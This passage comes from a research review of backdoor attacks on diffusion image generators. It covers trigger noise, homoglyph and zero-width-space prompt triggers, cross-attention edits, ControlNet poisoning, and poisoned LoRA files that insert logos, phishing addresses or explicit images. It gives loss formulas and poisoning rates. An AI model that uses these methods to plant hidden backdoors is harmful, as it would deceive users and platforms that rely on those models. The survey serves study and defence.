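(One line of the paper gives r the weight √(1−ᾱ_t) instead. That contradicts the paper's own definition of the process, and would make the mean −0.37 where it should be 0.)

The attacker wants the backdoor to work with the victim's unmodified sampling program. In each step, that program subtracts a multiple of the network's output and rescales the result. To follow the altered process backwards, it would also have to subtract (1−√α_t)·r, which it does not do. The network's output therefore has to include this amount. Setting the two versions of the step equal gives the loss for poisoned samples, which the attacker uses alongside the ordinary loss for clean ones:

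Clean: ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Poisoned: ‖ε + c_t·r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖², with c_t = √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t)

For the example pixel at √ᾱ_t = 0.5, c_t is about 0.43. If the random draw ε is 0.2, the noised pixel is 0.17, and the network should output 0.2 − 0.43 = −0.23, whereas a clean model should output 0.2. The sampler subtracts the output, so the negative value pushes the pixel up, towards the white of the target.

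### Poisoning rate, image quality and cost

Chou and colleagues tested BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10 with two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, and five targets, including a shoe and a hat. They started from a clean model that Google had released and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to measure how closely the output matched the target. The ranges below cover all ten combinations of trigger and target.

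| Poisoning rate | SSIM with the trigger | FID without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the original model) | About 0 | 14.8 |
| 5% | 0.27 to 0.65 | 8.1 to 9.9 |
| 10% | 0.92 to 0.99 | 7.4 to 11.0 |
| 20% | 0.99 to 1.00 | 7.7 to 12.9 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 7.7 to 20.1 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 7.2 to 55.4 |

They conclude that a 5% poisoning rate is enough in most cases, but these averages don't really support that for fine-tuning, where the output matched the target only partly at 5%. A fairer estimate for fine-tuning is 10%. The 5% rate was enough for models trained from scratch with the grey box, which reproduced the corner and hat targets almost perfectly. However, those models had an FID of about 18 on ordinary noise, so a victim who compared them with the original model might well have rejected them.

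The fine-tuned models, by contrast, had a better FID than the original at low poisoning rates. This was probably due to the extra training, since the researchers report that fine-tuning on clean data also improved the model. A victim who judges a download by its FID would therefore prefer the backdoored version. At high poisoning rates, the grey box damaged ordinary images much more than the stop sign did, and it accounts for all the FID scores above 15 in the table. Shrinking the grey box from 18 pixels across to 4 reduced the SSIM for the hat from 0.94 to 0.03.

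On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces at 256 by 256 pixels, the trigger was a pair of glasses and the target was a picture of a cat. A 20% rate worked, with an FID of 7.4 compared with 8.4 for the original. With the grey box and the hat, 20% was too little but 30% was enough.

The poisoning rate constrains an attacker who controls the training run less than it constrains an outsider, because the attacker can poison 50% of the data as easily as 5%. The only drawback is that the generated images may look visibly worse. Computing time is a greater constraint, but starting from a clean pretrained model reduces the time needed. Fine-tuning took 50 epochs, compared with 400 for training from scratch, and at a 50% poisoning rate the fine-tuned model reproduced the target image of a hat almost perfectly after 10 epochs.

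### TrojDiff and its special sampler

BadDiffusion always produces one fixed picture. Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, wanted triggers that could also produce varied pictures of a chosen class. Their triggered noise is a blend of a trigger image δ and weaker random noise:

x_T = (1−γ)·δ + γ·ε

With γ at 0.6, the trigger contributes 40% of its brightness and the noise keeps 60% of its usual strength. A white trigger pixel (δ = 1) combined with a random draw of −0.5 becomes 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The remaining randomness lets the model generate a different horse each time. The researchers either blended a picture of Hello Kitty into the noise or placed a white square in the corner of otherwise normal noise.

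After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, an image classifier recognised the intended class in most of the generated pictures.

| Target | CIFAR-10, blended | CIFAR-10, square | CelebA, blended | CelebA, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A class from the training data | 90.1% | 79.3% | 96.9% | 92.4% |
| A handwritten 8, from another dataset | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |

The class from the training data was horses for CIFAR-10 and smiling people with heavy make-up and slightly open mouths for the CelebA faces. The same classifier recognised only 90.0% of real test photographs of horses, so the blended trigger did about as well as the measure allows. A further attack reproduced a picture of Mickey Mouse almost exactly. When generation started from normal noise, the average FID on CIFAR-10 was at most 0.20 higher than for a model given the same amount of clean fine-tuning.

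The amount of randomness in the trigger needed tuning. With γ at 0.9, the triggered noise was so similar to normal noise that the success rate for horses fell to 83%. With γ at 0.3, traces of Hello Kitty remained in the pictures. A completely white square left a grey patch in the corner of the output because it gave the model no noise to work with there.

Unlike BadDiffusion, TrojDiff has the practical weakness of needing a special sampling program. Chen and colleagues train the network to predict only the random part of the noise, so the program has to account for the trigger. The attacker must therefore run that program or get it onto the victim's computer. A standard sampler would not produce the target, even from triggered noise.

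### Other samplers and other models

BadDiffusion works with only some standard software. The original DDPM sampler adds fresh random noise after each step, but faster samplers such as DPM-Solver, and DDIM in its usual configuration, are deterministic. With no fresh noise to offset, they give the network's output about half as much weight in each step, so the correction for the trigger has to be twice as large. For the example pixel, the correction would be −0.87 instead of −0.43, and the network should output −0.67.

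The attack failed almost completely with DDIM. At a 10% poisoning rate, with the stop sign as both trigger and target, the mean squared error between output and target was 0.009 with the original sampler and 0.128 with DDIM, close to the 0.148 of a clean model.

The same three researchers corrected this in their next attack. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, derived a general loss in which the factor on r depends on the sampler:

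‖ε − (2H_t/((1+ζ)·G_t²))·r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖²

H_t and G_t come from the noise schedule, and ζ is 1 for samplers that add fresh noise and 0 for deterministic ones. With ζ = 1 and the usual schedule, the formula reduces to BadDiffusion. Because ζ is set before training, the attacker must guess which sampler victims will use. This is probably not hard, since most people prefer a fast one.

On CIFAR-10, the method worked with seven samplers in nine configurations, and poisoning about 10% of the data was enough. CelebA-HQ required 20%, and the FID rose by 25–85%, which a careful victim would notice. Chou and colleagues also backdoored a latent diffusion model and score-based models, a related family with a different noise schedule.

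They extended the mathematics to text-to-image models, with one loss for noise triggers and another for caption triggers. Their main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 use only caption triggers. They trained a LoRA for 50,000 steps and left the text encoder unchanged. The made-up word "mignneko" worked well as a trigger on both of their datasets. The word "anonymous" worked on captions of faces but badly on Pokémon captions, where adding it hardly changed the encoder's output, so the image network couldn't distinguish captions with the trigger from those without it and tended to generate the target for both. Prompt triggers have since become a large research topic.

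### Triggers too faint to see

A grey box or a pair of glasses is easy to notice in noise. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) uses a program to design the trigger instead. The program alternates between two tasks. It first holds the network fixed, generates images in a few DDIM steps, and adjusts the trigger to bring them closer to the target. It then holds the trigger fixed and trains the network on clean and poisoned samples. In the main tests, the trigger could change each noise value by at most 0.2, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

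A network can detect such a pattern even though a person would not notice it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the trigger raises or lowers each of them by the full 0.2 in a fixed pattern, a program can add up the values of the triggered noise, reversing the sign wherever the pattern is negative, and get about 614. For pure noise, the same sum averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 55.

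With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a hat as the target, the mean squared error was 0.003, and the FID without the trigger was 11.8, compared with 12.8 for a clean model. Results were similar with 30% of CelebA-HQ poisoned. Li and colleagues also tried a trigger that differs every time, to evade detectors that look for one repeated pattern. By their definition, this version adds a second full-strength draw of random noise, so the starting values have a variance of 2 instead of 1, which a program could measure immediately even though a person wouldn't see it either.

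### Who would supply the trigger

All of these attacks need someone to put the trigger in the starting noise, and in ordinary text-to-image use it is hard to see who would. The user types a prompt, and the program generates the noise. Users can often choose the seed, a whole number that determines the noise, but they can't use it to add a stop sign. Searching for a seed that happens to produce the trigger wouldn't help, because even the faint trigger in the example above lies 11 standard deviations from what pure noise produces.

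Some software does accept a ready-made array of noise. An attacker who sends an array containing the trigger to someone else's service gets back a picture they already had, which might embarrass the operator but harms no other user. An attacker who controls the victim's software could make it display the target image without a backdoor. Chou and colleagues defend their scenario by noting that people already use third-party models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion. This shows that a tampered model could reach victims, but not that triggered noise could. They also suggest that a backdoored generator could produce biased datasets, but whoever generates the dataset would have to start from triggered noise.

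The threat is more plausible when the model takes a picture as input, because people often exchange pictures with strangers. In one test, a BadDiffusion model restored CIFAR-10 pictures that had added noise, missing lines or missing boxes, but produced the target image whenever the damaged picture contained the stop-sign trigger.

Li and colleagues attacked a text-guided editor, which fills in a masked part of a photograph according to a written instruction. They used a small network to design a separate faint trigger for each photograph, leaving the masked area untouched because any change there would be obvious. When the trigger was present, the editor ignored the instruction and drew a hat. The mean squared error was 0.007, and the FID on clean photographs was 1.01, compared with 1.00 before the attack. The attack took five epochs of fine-tuning on about 10,000 images, or around 30 minutes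 on one graphics card.

An attacker could publish such an editor and separately post photographs that carry the trigger. If a company built a photo-repair or image-to-image service on the model, the service would return the attacker's picture to any customer who uploaded one of those photographs. Someone has to upload one to that service for the attack to work, which limits it unless the service is popular or the attacker uploads the photographs personally. Resizing or compression might also destroy a faint trigger, much as JPEG compression weakened the pixel changes in the textual inversion experiments.

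### The same mechanism as a lock

A developer can also plant a backdoor to protect a model. Li and colleagues suggest using their editor's trigger as a watermark. If a suspect model returns the hat for triggered photographs, it probably derives from the owner's model. With 50 queries, the mean squared error was 0.02 for the watermarked model and 0.45 for an unrelated one, so a threshold of 0.1 separates them.

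While a watermark only proves theft after it happens, *GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the backdoor so that the model works only with the trigger. It uses diffusion bridge models, which start from a picture instead of noise and turn it into another picture, such as a sharper version. The trigger is a signature on the input picture, and without it the model produces an image with a warning text. The owner keeps the signing program on a separate server and signs pictures for paying customers, so a thief who copies the weights from a customer's computer cannot use them.

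In tests of sharpening and enlarging CelebA faces, at most 0.06% of unsigned pictures produced a usable result, and the model wrongly rejected at most 0.25% of signed ones. Image quality drops somewhat for paying customers. For enlargement, FID rose from 12.7 to 16.2 in one model and from 13.4 to 28.6 in another.

Qin and colleagues first tried a fixed signature, the same small patch of noise for every picture. They then simulated a theft, using the stolen weights and some pairs of input and correct output to search for a pattern that restored normal results. The pattern they found unlocked 98.5% of pictures for enlargement, 69.2% for filling gaps and 99.97% for sharpening. They therefore trained a second network that computes a different signature for each picture and blends it in at 10% strength. The same search then unlocked at most 0.04% of pictures.

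The break-in also suggests that someone who holds the weights could search for a fixed trigger planted by an attacker. This thief knows what a correct result looks like and can search for the pattern that produces it. The search would be harder for the buyer of a backdoored model, because the buyer does not know which picture the attacker chose.

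## Experiments that hide a trigger in the prompt

A trigger in the prompt is easier to deliver than one in the starting noise, because users type prompts themselves and often copy them from others. An attacker could post prompts that contain the trigger, or offer a tool, advertised as improving prompts, that inserts it. The attacker still has to get an altered model onto the victim's computer, so most of these experiments assume an attacker who can change the weights and publish the altered model. The experiments differ mainly in which part of the model they alter.

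### The text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, changed only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their main triggers were homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different codes. For example, replacing a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one gives the encoder a different token without visibly changing the prompt.

The attacker trains a copy of the original encoder to return the same numbers as the original for ordinary prompts, but to respond to prompts containing the trigger with the numbers the original gives for a sentence the attacker chose. For example, if the trigger is a Cyrillic "o" and the chosen sentence describes the singer Rick Astley, a prompt for a boat on a lake produces a picture of Astley when one "o" in the prompt is Cyrillic, even though the image network is unaltered. In a milder version, the trigger only adds an attribute,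 such as a black-and-white style.

The attacker needs a copy of the encoder, which anyone can download, and a collection of English sentences, but no images. The attack doesn't depend on what software the victim runs the encoder in. Inserting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single V100 chip. Developers tend to install a text encoder without training it further, so the backdoor usually doesn't have to survive fine-tuning. The backdoor can also affect software other than image generators. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into a program that searches LAION's five billion images by text, and the triggers made it return pictures close to the attacker's descriptions.

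Parts of the original prompt sometimes still appeared in the image until the attacker replaced more than one character, and the added attributes did not always change how celebrities looked. Struppek and colleagues measured similarity between encodings and between images and text, not success rates, so the success rates for this method come from later work.

They also used the method to make a model safer by training the encoder to treat words related to nudity as if they were blank. The protection covers only the chosen words, so a prompt about taking a shower might still produce a nude picture.

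### The denoising network

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BadT2I, which trains a backdoor into the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and leaves the encoder unchanged. The attacker controls the training run and changes the loss as well as the data, so the attack goes beyond the data poisoning named in the title. The victim either pays the attacker to train a model or downloads one the attacker has published. The trigger is a zero-width space, which is invisible on screen.

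To replace dogs with cats, the attacker trains a new network using a frozen copy of the original as a teacher. When the prompt contains both the trigger and the word "dog", the new network learns to match the teacher's prediction for "cat". Without the trigger, it learns to match the teacher's prediction for "dog". The training used 500 captioned pictures.

The swap worked in 65.8% of images for dogs and cats and in 73.0% for motorbikes and bicycles. Three added styles appeared in 60% to 76% of images. A fixed patch in the corner succeeded more often, in 88.5% to 98.8% of images, and the network learned it in a quarter as many training steps. FID on ordinary prompts stayed between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the clean model.

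The attack also affected related words. A triggered prompt for a puppy produced a kitten, although "puppy" did not appear in the attack's training data. Nightshade's effect spread to related words in the same way, but here the spread happens only when the trigger is present.

When Zhai and colleagues first used a trigger made of ordinary words, "I love diffusion", prompts with only some of those words also produced the patch. They fixed this by training the model to treat incomplete and misplaced versions of the phrase as normal prompts. The patch then appeared only when a prompt began with the whole phrase.

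The backdoor also survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, after which the mean squared error between the patch and the attacker's image was only 0.068. Fine-tuning on captions with the trigger in its usual place removed the backdoor quickly, but a victim would first have to discover the trigger.

### A concept learned from a few pictures

Personalisation methods teach a model one new subject, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) used these methods to plant a backdoor by pairing a phrase with photographs that don't match it. In one example, they paired photographs of a Chow Chow with the phrase "beautiful car", and the model then drew that dog whenever a prompt contained the phrase.

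The attack needs only a few images, or even one, and minutes of training. It can also target a particular object or person. Huang and colleagues point out that an image of a specific politician can do more harm than an image of an arbitrary person.

The result depends on the personalisation method. Textual inversion adds the trigger phrase to the encoder's vocabulary as a new word and changes nothing else in the model, so prompts without the phrase cannot set off the backdoor. DreamBooth keeps the existing tokens and trains the denoising network. The network has already learned what the words in the phrase mean, so it sometimes generates the attacker's subject and sometimes the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues found textual inversion more effective and harder to notice.

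### The cross-attention weights

The attack that Wang, Guo and colleagues describe in *EvilEdit* requires only the model's weights, with no training or images. A model's cross-attention layers multiply the encoded prompt by fixed matrices to get the keys and values that steer the image. According to *Awakening the Hydra*, EvilEdit calculates new matrices directly, so that the trigger has the same effect as the attacker's target.

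All of these triggers are particular strings, so a defender could in principle find them by trying many candidates. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SemBD, which instead defines the trigger by its meaning, as a combination of subject, action, object and place in any wording. A hypothetical trigger is "a child feeding ducks in a park", which a user could also phrase as "ducks in a park being fed by a child".

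This works because the text encoder gives paraphrases similar encodings. If the encodings of two prompts differ by at most ε, the keys computed from them differ by at most

ε·‖W_k‖

where W_k is the matrix that produces the keys and ‖W_k‖ is its size. The same holds for the values. An altered matrix therefore treats two close paraphrases almost alike. The attack adjusts both matrices on a set of paraphrases, and also trains on fragments of the description so that an incomplete version gives a normal picture.

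Chen, Jiang and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, and detection rates of only 2% to 25.8% for existing defences that inspect prompts. A user could set off such a backdoor just by describing the scene, but few users will happen to describe that exact combination. A broader trigger would be easier for testers to find. The word pairs that Naseh and colleagues planted, such as "president" and "writing", are much more likely to appear in a prompt by accident.

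### The control picture

Some users guide a model with a picture as well as a prompt. ControlNet is an add-on network that takes a sketch, a pose or a map of an image's edges and adds a correction to the main model's output at every denoising step. *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) tests an attack in which the trigger is a small logo in the corner of this control picture, with no trigger in the prompt. The logo is meant to make the model produce a sexually explicit image.

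They trained each ControlNet on 1,000 pictures with the ordinary loss, for up to 100 epochs, and varied only the share of poison.

| Pictures | Main model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

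At a poisoning rate of 1%, ten poisoned pictures gave a success rate above 90% in two of the four cases and exactly 90% in another. But more poison did not always help. On faces with Stable Diffusion 2, success fell from 98% to 74% when the amount of poison increased fivefold. That gap is too large to be explained by the random choice of 100 test pictures, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs.

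Users can also weaken the backdoor without knowing it, by reducing how strongly the control picture steers the result. The explicit image hardly ever appeared when this setting was below 0.4 on a scale up to 1.

Lapid and Dubin assume the attacker supplies only data, which would make this attack unusually easy to carry out. But each poisoned example pairs the edges of one photograph with a different picture. A developer who computes the edge maps from the training pictures, as is normal, would never create such a pair. The attacker would have to supply ready-made pairs to a developer who doesn't check them, or publish the finished ControlNet, which is easy since Hugging Face already hosts more than 1,100 of them.

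### Several backdoors in one model

People often modify a shared model and upload it again, so one model could accumulate backdoors from attackers who don't know about one another. *Awakening the Hydra* simulated this with eight attackers who altered Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn. Each added its own set of word swaps, such as a sandwich in place of sunglasses. The table gives the results for prompts from LAION, as judged by people.

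| Method used by all eight attackers | Success, 50 swaps | Success, 500 swaps | Ordinary prompts correct, 50 swaps | Ordinary prompts correct, 500 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 78% | 26% | 60% | 22% |
| Encoder attack of Struppek and colleagues | 74% | 63% | 91% | 81% |
| Nightshade | 82% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Hydra | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

With the older methods, either attack success or performance on ordinary prompts fell as more swaps were added. Hydra, the new method, avoids most of this decline by searching for rare trigger words that move one concept towards its target without disturbing the others. The choice of trigger words mainly protects performance on ordinary prompts. In a test with 50 swaps and random trigger words, attacks still succeeded 92.5% of the time, but the model drew only 45.3% of ordinary prompts correctly.

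A Hydra backdoor also survived later attacks that used other methods. After five different attacks on the same model, the backdoor's success rate had fallen from 98.8% to 89.2%.

The comparison with older methods is less reliable than the results for Hydra. The EvilEdit figures are identical for three different sets of test prompts, which is very unlikely to be correct. VillanDiffusion, the attack by Chou and colleagues that accepts both noise and caption triggers, scored 0% with human judges in every setting, though other researchers have made it work well. Some of the older methods may have been a poor fit for this test.

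### Damage to prompts without the trigger

Most papers report that a backdoored model handles ordinary prompts about as well as before. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, suspected that averages over general captions hide local damage. If one caption in 100 asks for a black-and-white picture and the CLIP alignment score of those pictures drops by 0.10, the average over all captions falls by only 0.001.

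In one experiment, researchers used the encoder attack of Struppek and colleagues to link a trigger, the character "6", to a black-and-white style. They then tested 120 prompts that specified this style but did not contain the trigger, and 120 neutral prompts. The altered model often produced colour images for the style prompts. CLIP alignment fell by as much as 0.10 on these prompts, about a third of its usual value, but barely changed on the neutral ones. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

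Chen and Zhu attribute this to how the encoder learns the backdoor. Training pulls triggered prompts of every kind towards the encoding of "black and white photo", which distorts the region around it. They measure the distortion as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a prompt's clean and altered encodings. On average, it was 9.4 times as large for black-and-white prompts as for neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 for a blur effect and 1.5 for a backdoor that produced dogs.

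The dog backdoor caused no significant overall drop in alignment. Chen and Zhu's figures give little support to their claim that it still badly damaged a few prompts. For the worst 5% of dog-related prompts, the score fell by 0.026, compared with 0.023 for unrelated prompts, and at the worst 1% the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. Textual inversion, which leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged, also did little damage. The problem therefore seems real for styles planted by retraining the encoder, but Chen and Zhu did not test attacks on the denoising network.

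This side effect is a problem for an attacker, because users who ask for the target style will notice that the model no longer reproduces it properly.

### Nine attacks under one protocol

Each of these groups chose its own targets, judges and test prompts, so their success rates are hard to compare. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests nine published attacks with common measures and describes them all with one three-part training objective. The first part penalises the model when a triggered prompt doesn't produce the attacker's target, the second does the same for triggered noise, and the third penalises any change in the output for normal inputs. Each attack weights these parts differently. For example, BadDiffusion gives no weight to the prompt part, and BadT2I gives none to the noise part.

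For most prompt attacks, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the pictures. They report two measures besides the attack success rate. The preservation rate is the share of the prompt's other details that still appear in the picture when the prompt contains a trigger, and accuracy is the share of details that are correct when the prompt has no trigger.

To compute these two scores, GPT-4o breaks the prompt into yes-or-no questions. For "three black dogs", the questions would be whether the picture contains a dog, whether there are three, and whether they are black. If three of four answers are yes, the score is 75%. Lin and colleagues also recorded FID, running time, the amount of poisoned data, and similarity scores computed by other models.

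The main test was to swap a dog for a cat.

| Attack | Success | Rest of the scene kept | Accuracy without the trigger | Time | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues, text encoder | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.4% | 4.8 minutes | 25,600 |
| Huang and colleagues, textual inversion | 88.7% | 30.3% | 84.3% | 39 minutes | 6 |
| EvilEdit, cross-attention | 61.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 17 seconds | 0 |
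| Huang and colleagues, DreamBooth | 51.3% | 60.2% | 70.9% | 44 minutes | 6 |
| Zhai and colleagues, denoising network | 40.3% | 82.2% | 83.9% | 3.8 hours | 500 |

No attack did well on everything. The encoder attack almost always drew a cat but lost nearly all of the remaining scene, which a user would notice at once. The scene was lost partly because Lin and colleagues used the version that replaces the whole prompt. EvilEdit kept most of the scene but failed to draw the cat about 40% of the time. It took 17 seconds rather than the one second given in its paper's subtitle, but it was still hundreds of times faster than BadT2I. *STEDiff* reports that much of the usual fine-tuning for such backdoors is redundant, so the slower attacks could probably be run with less computation.

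The success rates depend heavily on which model judges the images. BadT2I's rate was 40.3% when judged by GPT-4o and 24.8% when judged by a standard image classifier. Zhai and colleagues had measured 65.8% on a slightly older version of Stable Diffusion, using a classifier they trained themselves. DreamBooth scored higher than EvilEdit with the standard classifier but lower with GPT-4o. Differences of 10 or 20 points between papers are therefore weak evidence that one attack works better than another.

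Attacks did better when the target didn't contradict the prompt. With a black-and-white style as the target, BadT2I succeeded 91.3% of the time and kept 90.7% of the other details. The version of the encoder attack that only adds an attribute succeeded 96.3% of the time but kept 65.9% of them.

In the test with a patch in the corner, BadT2I reached 99.6%, while the data-only attack of Pan and colleagues, which adds patches and false captions to the training set, reached 34.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to their varied prompts, since Pan and colleagues had tested short captions of the form "a photo of a garbage truck". But the data-only model also performed poorly overall, with 19.5% accuracy on ordinary prompts and an FID of 105, compared with 84.5% and 21 for BadT2I. Pan and colleagues had fine-tuned on small collections with one caption pattern. If Lin and colleagues did the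 same, the model may have lost much of its ability to follow other prompts, whether or not the data was poisoned. The result shows that this attack is a poor way to hide a backdoor in a general-purpose generator, but it is weak evidence about data-only attacks on a large and varied training set.

For attacks with one fixed target picture, Lin and colleagues measured the mean squared error between the output and the target. The four noise attacks used a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned.

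| Attack | Trigger | Error | FID without the trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Noise | 0.020 | 18.2 | 1.1 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | Noise | 0.030 | 13.5 | 1.1 hours |
| TrojDiff | Noise | 0.070 | 19.7 | 23 hours |
| Invisible trigger of Li and colleagues | Noise | 0.095 | 58.2 | 9 hours |
| VillanDiffusion, prompt version | The words "latte coffee" | 0.001 | 28.8 | 29 hours |

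The prompt version of VillanDiffusion reproduced the target most closely, but all of its training data was poisoned. Its FID isn't comparable with the others because the experiment used a different model and different images.

The invisible trigger did far worse than in the original experiments by Li and colleagues, which used half as much poison and a different target. The reason is unclear. Lin and colleagues list a grey box as the trigger for this attack too, although the method is supposed to design its own faint pattern, so they may not have tested quite the same attack.

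All the text-to-image tests in the benchmark used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has one text encoder and a U-Net, so they provide no direct evidence about newer designs.

### Diffusion transformers, video and multimodal models

Stable Diffusion 3 combines the outputs of three text encoders, two CLIP models and T5-XXL. An attacker who alters only one encoder might fail because the other two still encode the real prompt. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, tested this by applying the method of Struppek and colleagues to each encoder separately and to every combination of them.

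| Attacker's aim | Fewest encoders that worked as well as all three | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | The larger CLIP encoder | 100% |
| Add a style | Both CLIP encoders | 100% |
| Change an action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% |
| Replace the whole prompt | All three | 98% |

Extra encoders gave substantial protection only against attacks that replace the whole prompt, and altering the two CLIP encoders still succeeded in 70% of those attacks. Actions were harder to change, probably because the image network also strongly affects how two figures are arranged. The attacker doesn't need to retrain whole encoders. Small LoRA-type additions, amounting to at most 0.2% of the encoders' 5.6 billion parameters, succeeded 77% of the time for actions and at least 99% for the other aims.

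These rates come from small tests, with 50 captions for styles and whole prompts. Chen, Jeong and colleagues also didn't measure how much of the rest of the scene survived, which the encoder attack did poorly at preserving in BackdoorDM. Because they left the transformer unchanged, the experiment mainly shows that text encoders remain a weak point in newer systems.

Other experiments have also planted backdoors in diffusion transformers. Chen, Jeong and colleagues cite TWIST, an earlier attack that turned dogs into cats in FLUX by editing one of its two encoders. *Awakening the Hydra*, which trains the image network as well, reports a success rate of 94.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 98.8% on version 1.5. Including other groups' data-only attacks on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, there are only a handful of experiments, on three open models. They show that the newer architecture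 doesn't prevent backdoors, but not whether it makes them harder to plant. Attacks that edit separate cross-attention matrices, such as EvilEdit and SemBD, would need some adaptation, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 processes words and image regions in shared layers.

All the generation experiments above produced still images, and Lin and colleagues leave text-to-video for future work. An encoder attack would probably also work on a video generator with a separate text encoder, since the video network would receive the same false description. A unified multimodal model, which handles text and images in one network, may have no separate encoder to replace, so an attacker would have to alter the main network. An attacker could do that if the weights are open, but if a company keeps them private, the attack would require an insider or poisoned training data.

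## Experiments on add-ons and synthetic data passed to other users

Someone who downloads a LoRA may merge it with others and publish the result. A company that downloads an image generator may train a different model on the generator's output. An attacker who tampers with the original LoRA or generator could therefore affect people who never downloaded it.

### How LoRA files spread

LoRA files are usually between 2 and 200 megabytes, small enough for users to collect dozens. People train 868,069 LoRAs a month on Civitai, according to a case study by the computing company Runpod cited in *Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). The most popular get hundreds of thousands of downloads or more. Users choose mainly by preview pictures, titles and ratings, which don't reveal everything the weights can do.

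For a tiny example of the correction B·A that a LoRA makes, take a layer with a 3-by-3 weight matrix W, a column B = (1, 0, 2) and a row A = (0.1, 0, 0.3). Multiplying each number in B by each number in A gives the update B·A:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The program that loads the file adds α·B·A to W, where α is a strength that the user sets, typically between 0 and 1. At a strength of 0.5, the 0.6 in the corner becomes 0.3.

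Two LoRAs can be merged simply by adding their updates. If a second LoRA changes the corner by −0.1, the merged change at full strength is 0.5, so most of the first LoRA's effect remains. The result is a single set of numbers that doesn't record which part came from which file. A user who uploads it passes on whatever the original LoRAs contained. Merging is common enough that a search for "lora merge" on Civitai returned 20,802 results in 2025. The add-on market therefore works like a software supply chain, in which programs include components written by strangers.

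### Ordinary words and secret keys

Chen and colleagues built PoisonLoRA, an attack on this market in which the attacker publishes an altered copy of a popular LoRA. In one version, concept hijacking, an ordinary word in the prompt makes the LoRA add something the attacker wants to promote, such as a Nike logo for "sportswear" or the address of a phishing site for "sexy". The researchers describe propaganda as another use, but they tested only the logo and the address. In the other version, task injection, the LoRA works normally until someone types a secret key, and then it produces sexually explicit or bloody pictures.

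Ordinary users can encounter the logo by accident, but only someone who knows the key will see the explicit pictures, so the key mainly harms the platform whose service generates them. Anyone with a good graphics card can already make such pictures with an open model, so the key is most useful to someone who wants to exploit another company's service or sell access to it.

The researchers planted the logo and the address by training a new LoRA to imitate the popular one while learning the extra association. Training took 17 to 25 minutes. For the keys, they edited cross-attention weights directly, as EvilEdit does, which took 17 seconds and required no images. They tested each of the four goals on five LoRAs.

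| Planted behaviour | What sets it off | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nike logo | "sportswear" and the LoRA's own style word | 91% to 96% |
| Phishing address | "sexy" and the LoRA's own style word | 86% to 98% |
| Sexually explicit pictures | A secret key | 85% to 99% |
| Bloody pictures | A secret key | 90% to 100% |

The average over all 20 combinations is 93%, slightly below the "approximately 100%" that Chen and colleagues report in their abstract for tests on the sharing platforms. The result also depends on the style word. Without it, the phishing address appeared in 89% of pictures from one LoRA but only 11% from another.

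Six earlier methods, including Nightshade and VillanDiffusion, never exceeded a 7.4% success rate when the researchers adapted them to LoRA training with 50 pictures. Clean LoRAs produced the Nike logo about as often. Most of those methods were designed for larger training runs, so the comparison mainly shows that they adapt badly to LoRAs. PoisonLoRA itself also works less well when the LoRA is very small. A LoRA's rank is the number of columns in B (1 in the example above), and success with the phishing address rose from almost zero at rank 4 to over 95% at rank 32.

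### Other base models and repeated merging

A user may load a LoRA into a different base model from the one its creator used, or change its strength. Both alter the final weights of the layers the LoRA modifies. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the poisoned LoRA to keep working when its weights shift slightly in the most damaging direction.

They made all the poisoned files on one base model, DreamShaper, and tested the logo and the address on eight base models. Success ranged from 94% to 100% on the four models they used on Civitai, and from 83% to 100% on the five they used on Liblib, a Chinese sharing platform. DreamShaper was on both platforms. All the LoRAs were for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family, so the tests don't show whether the attack works on newer architectures.

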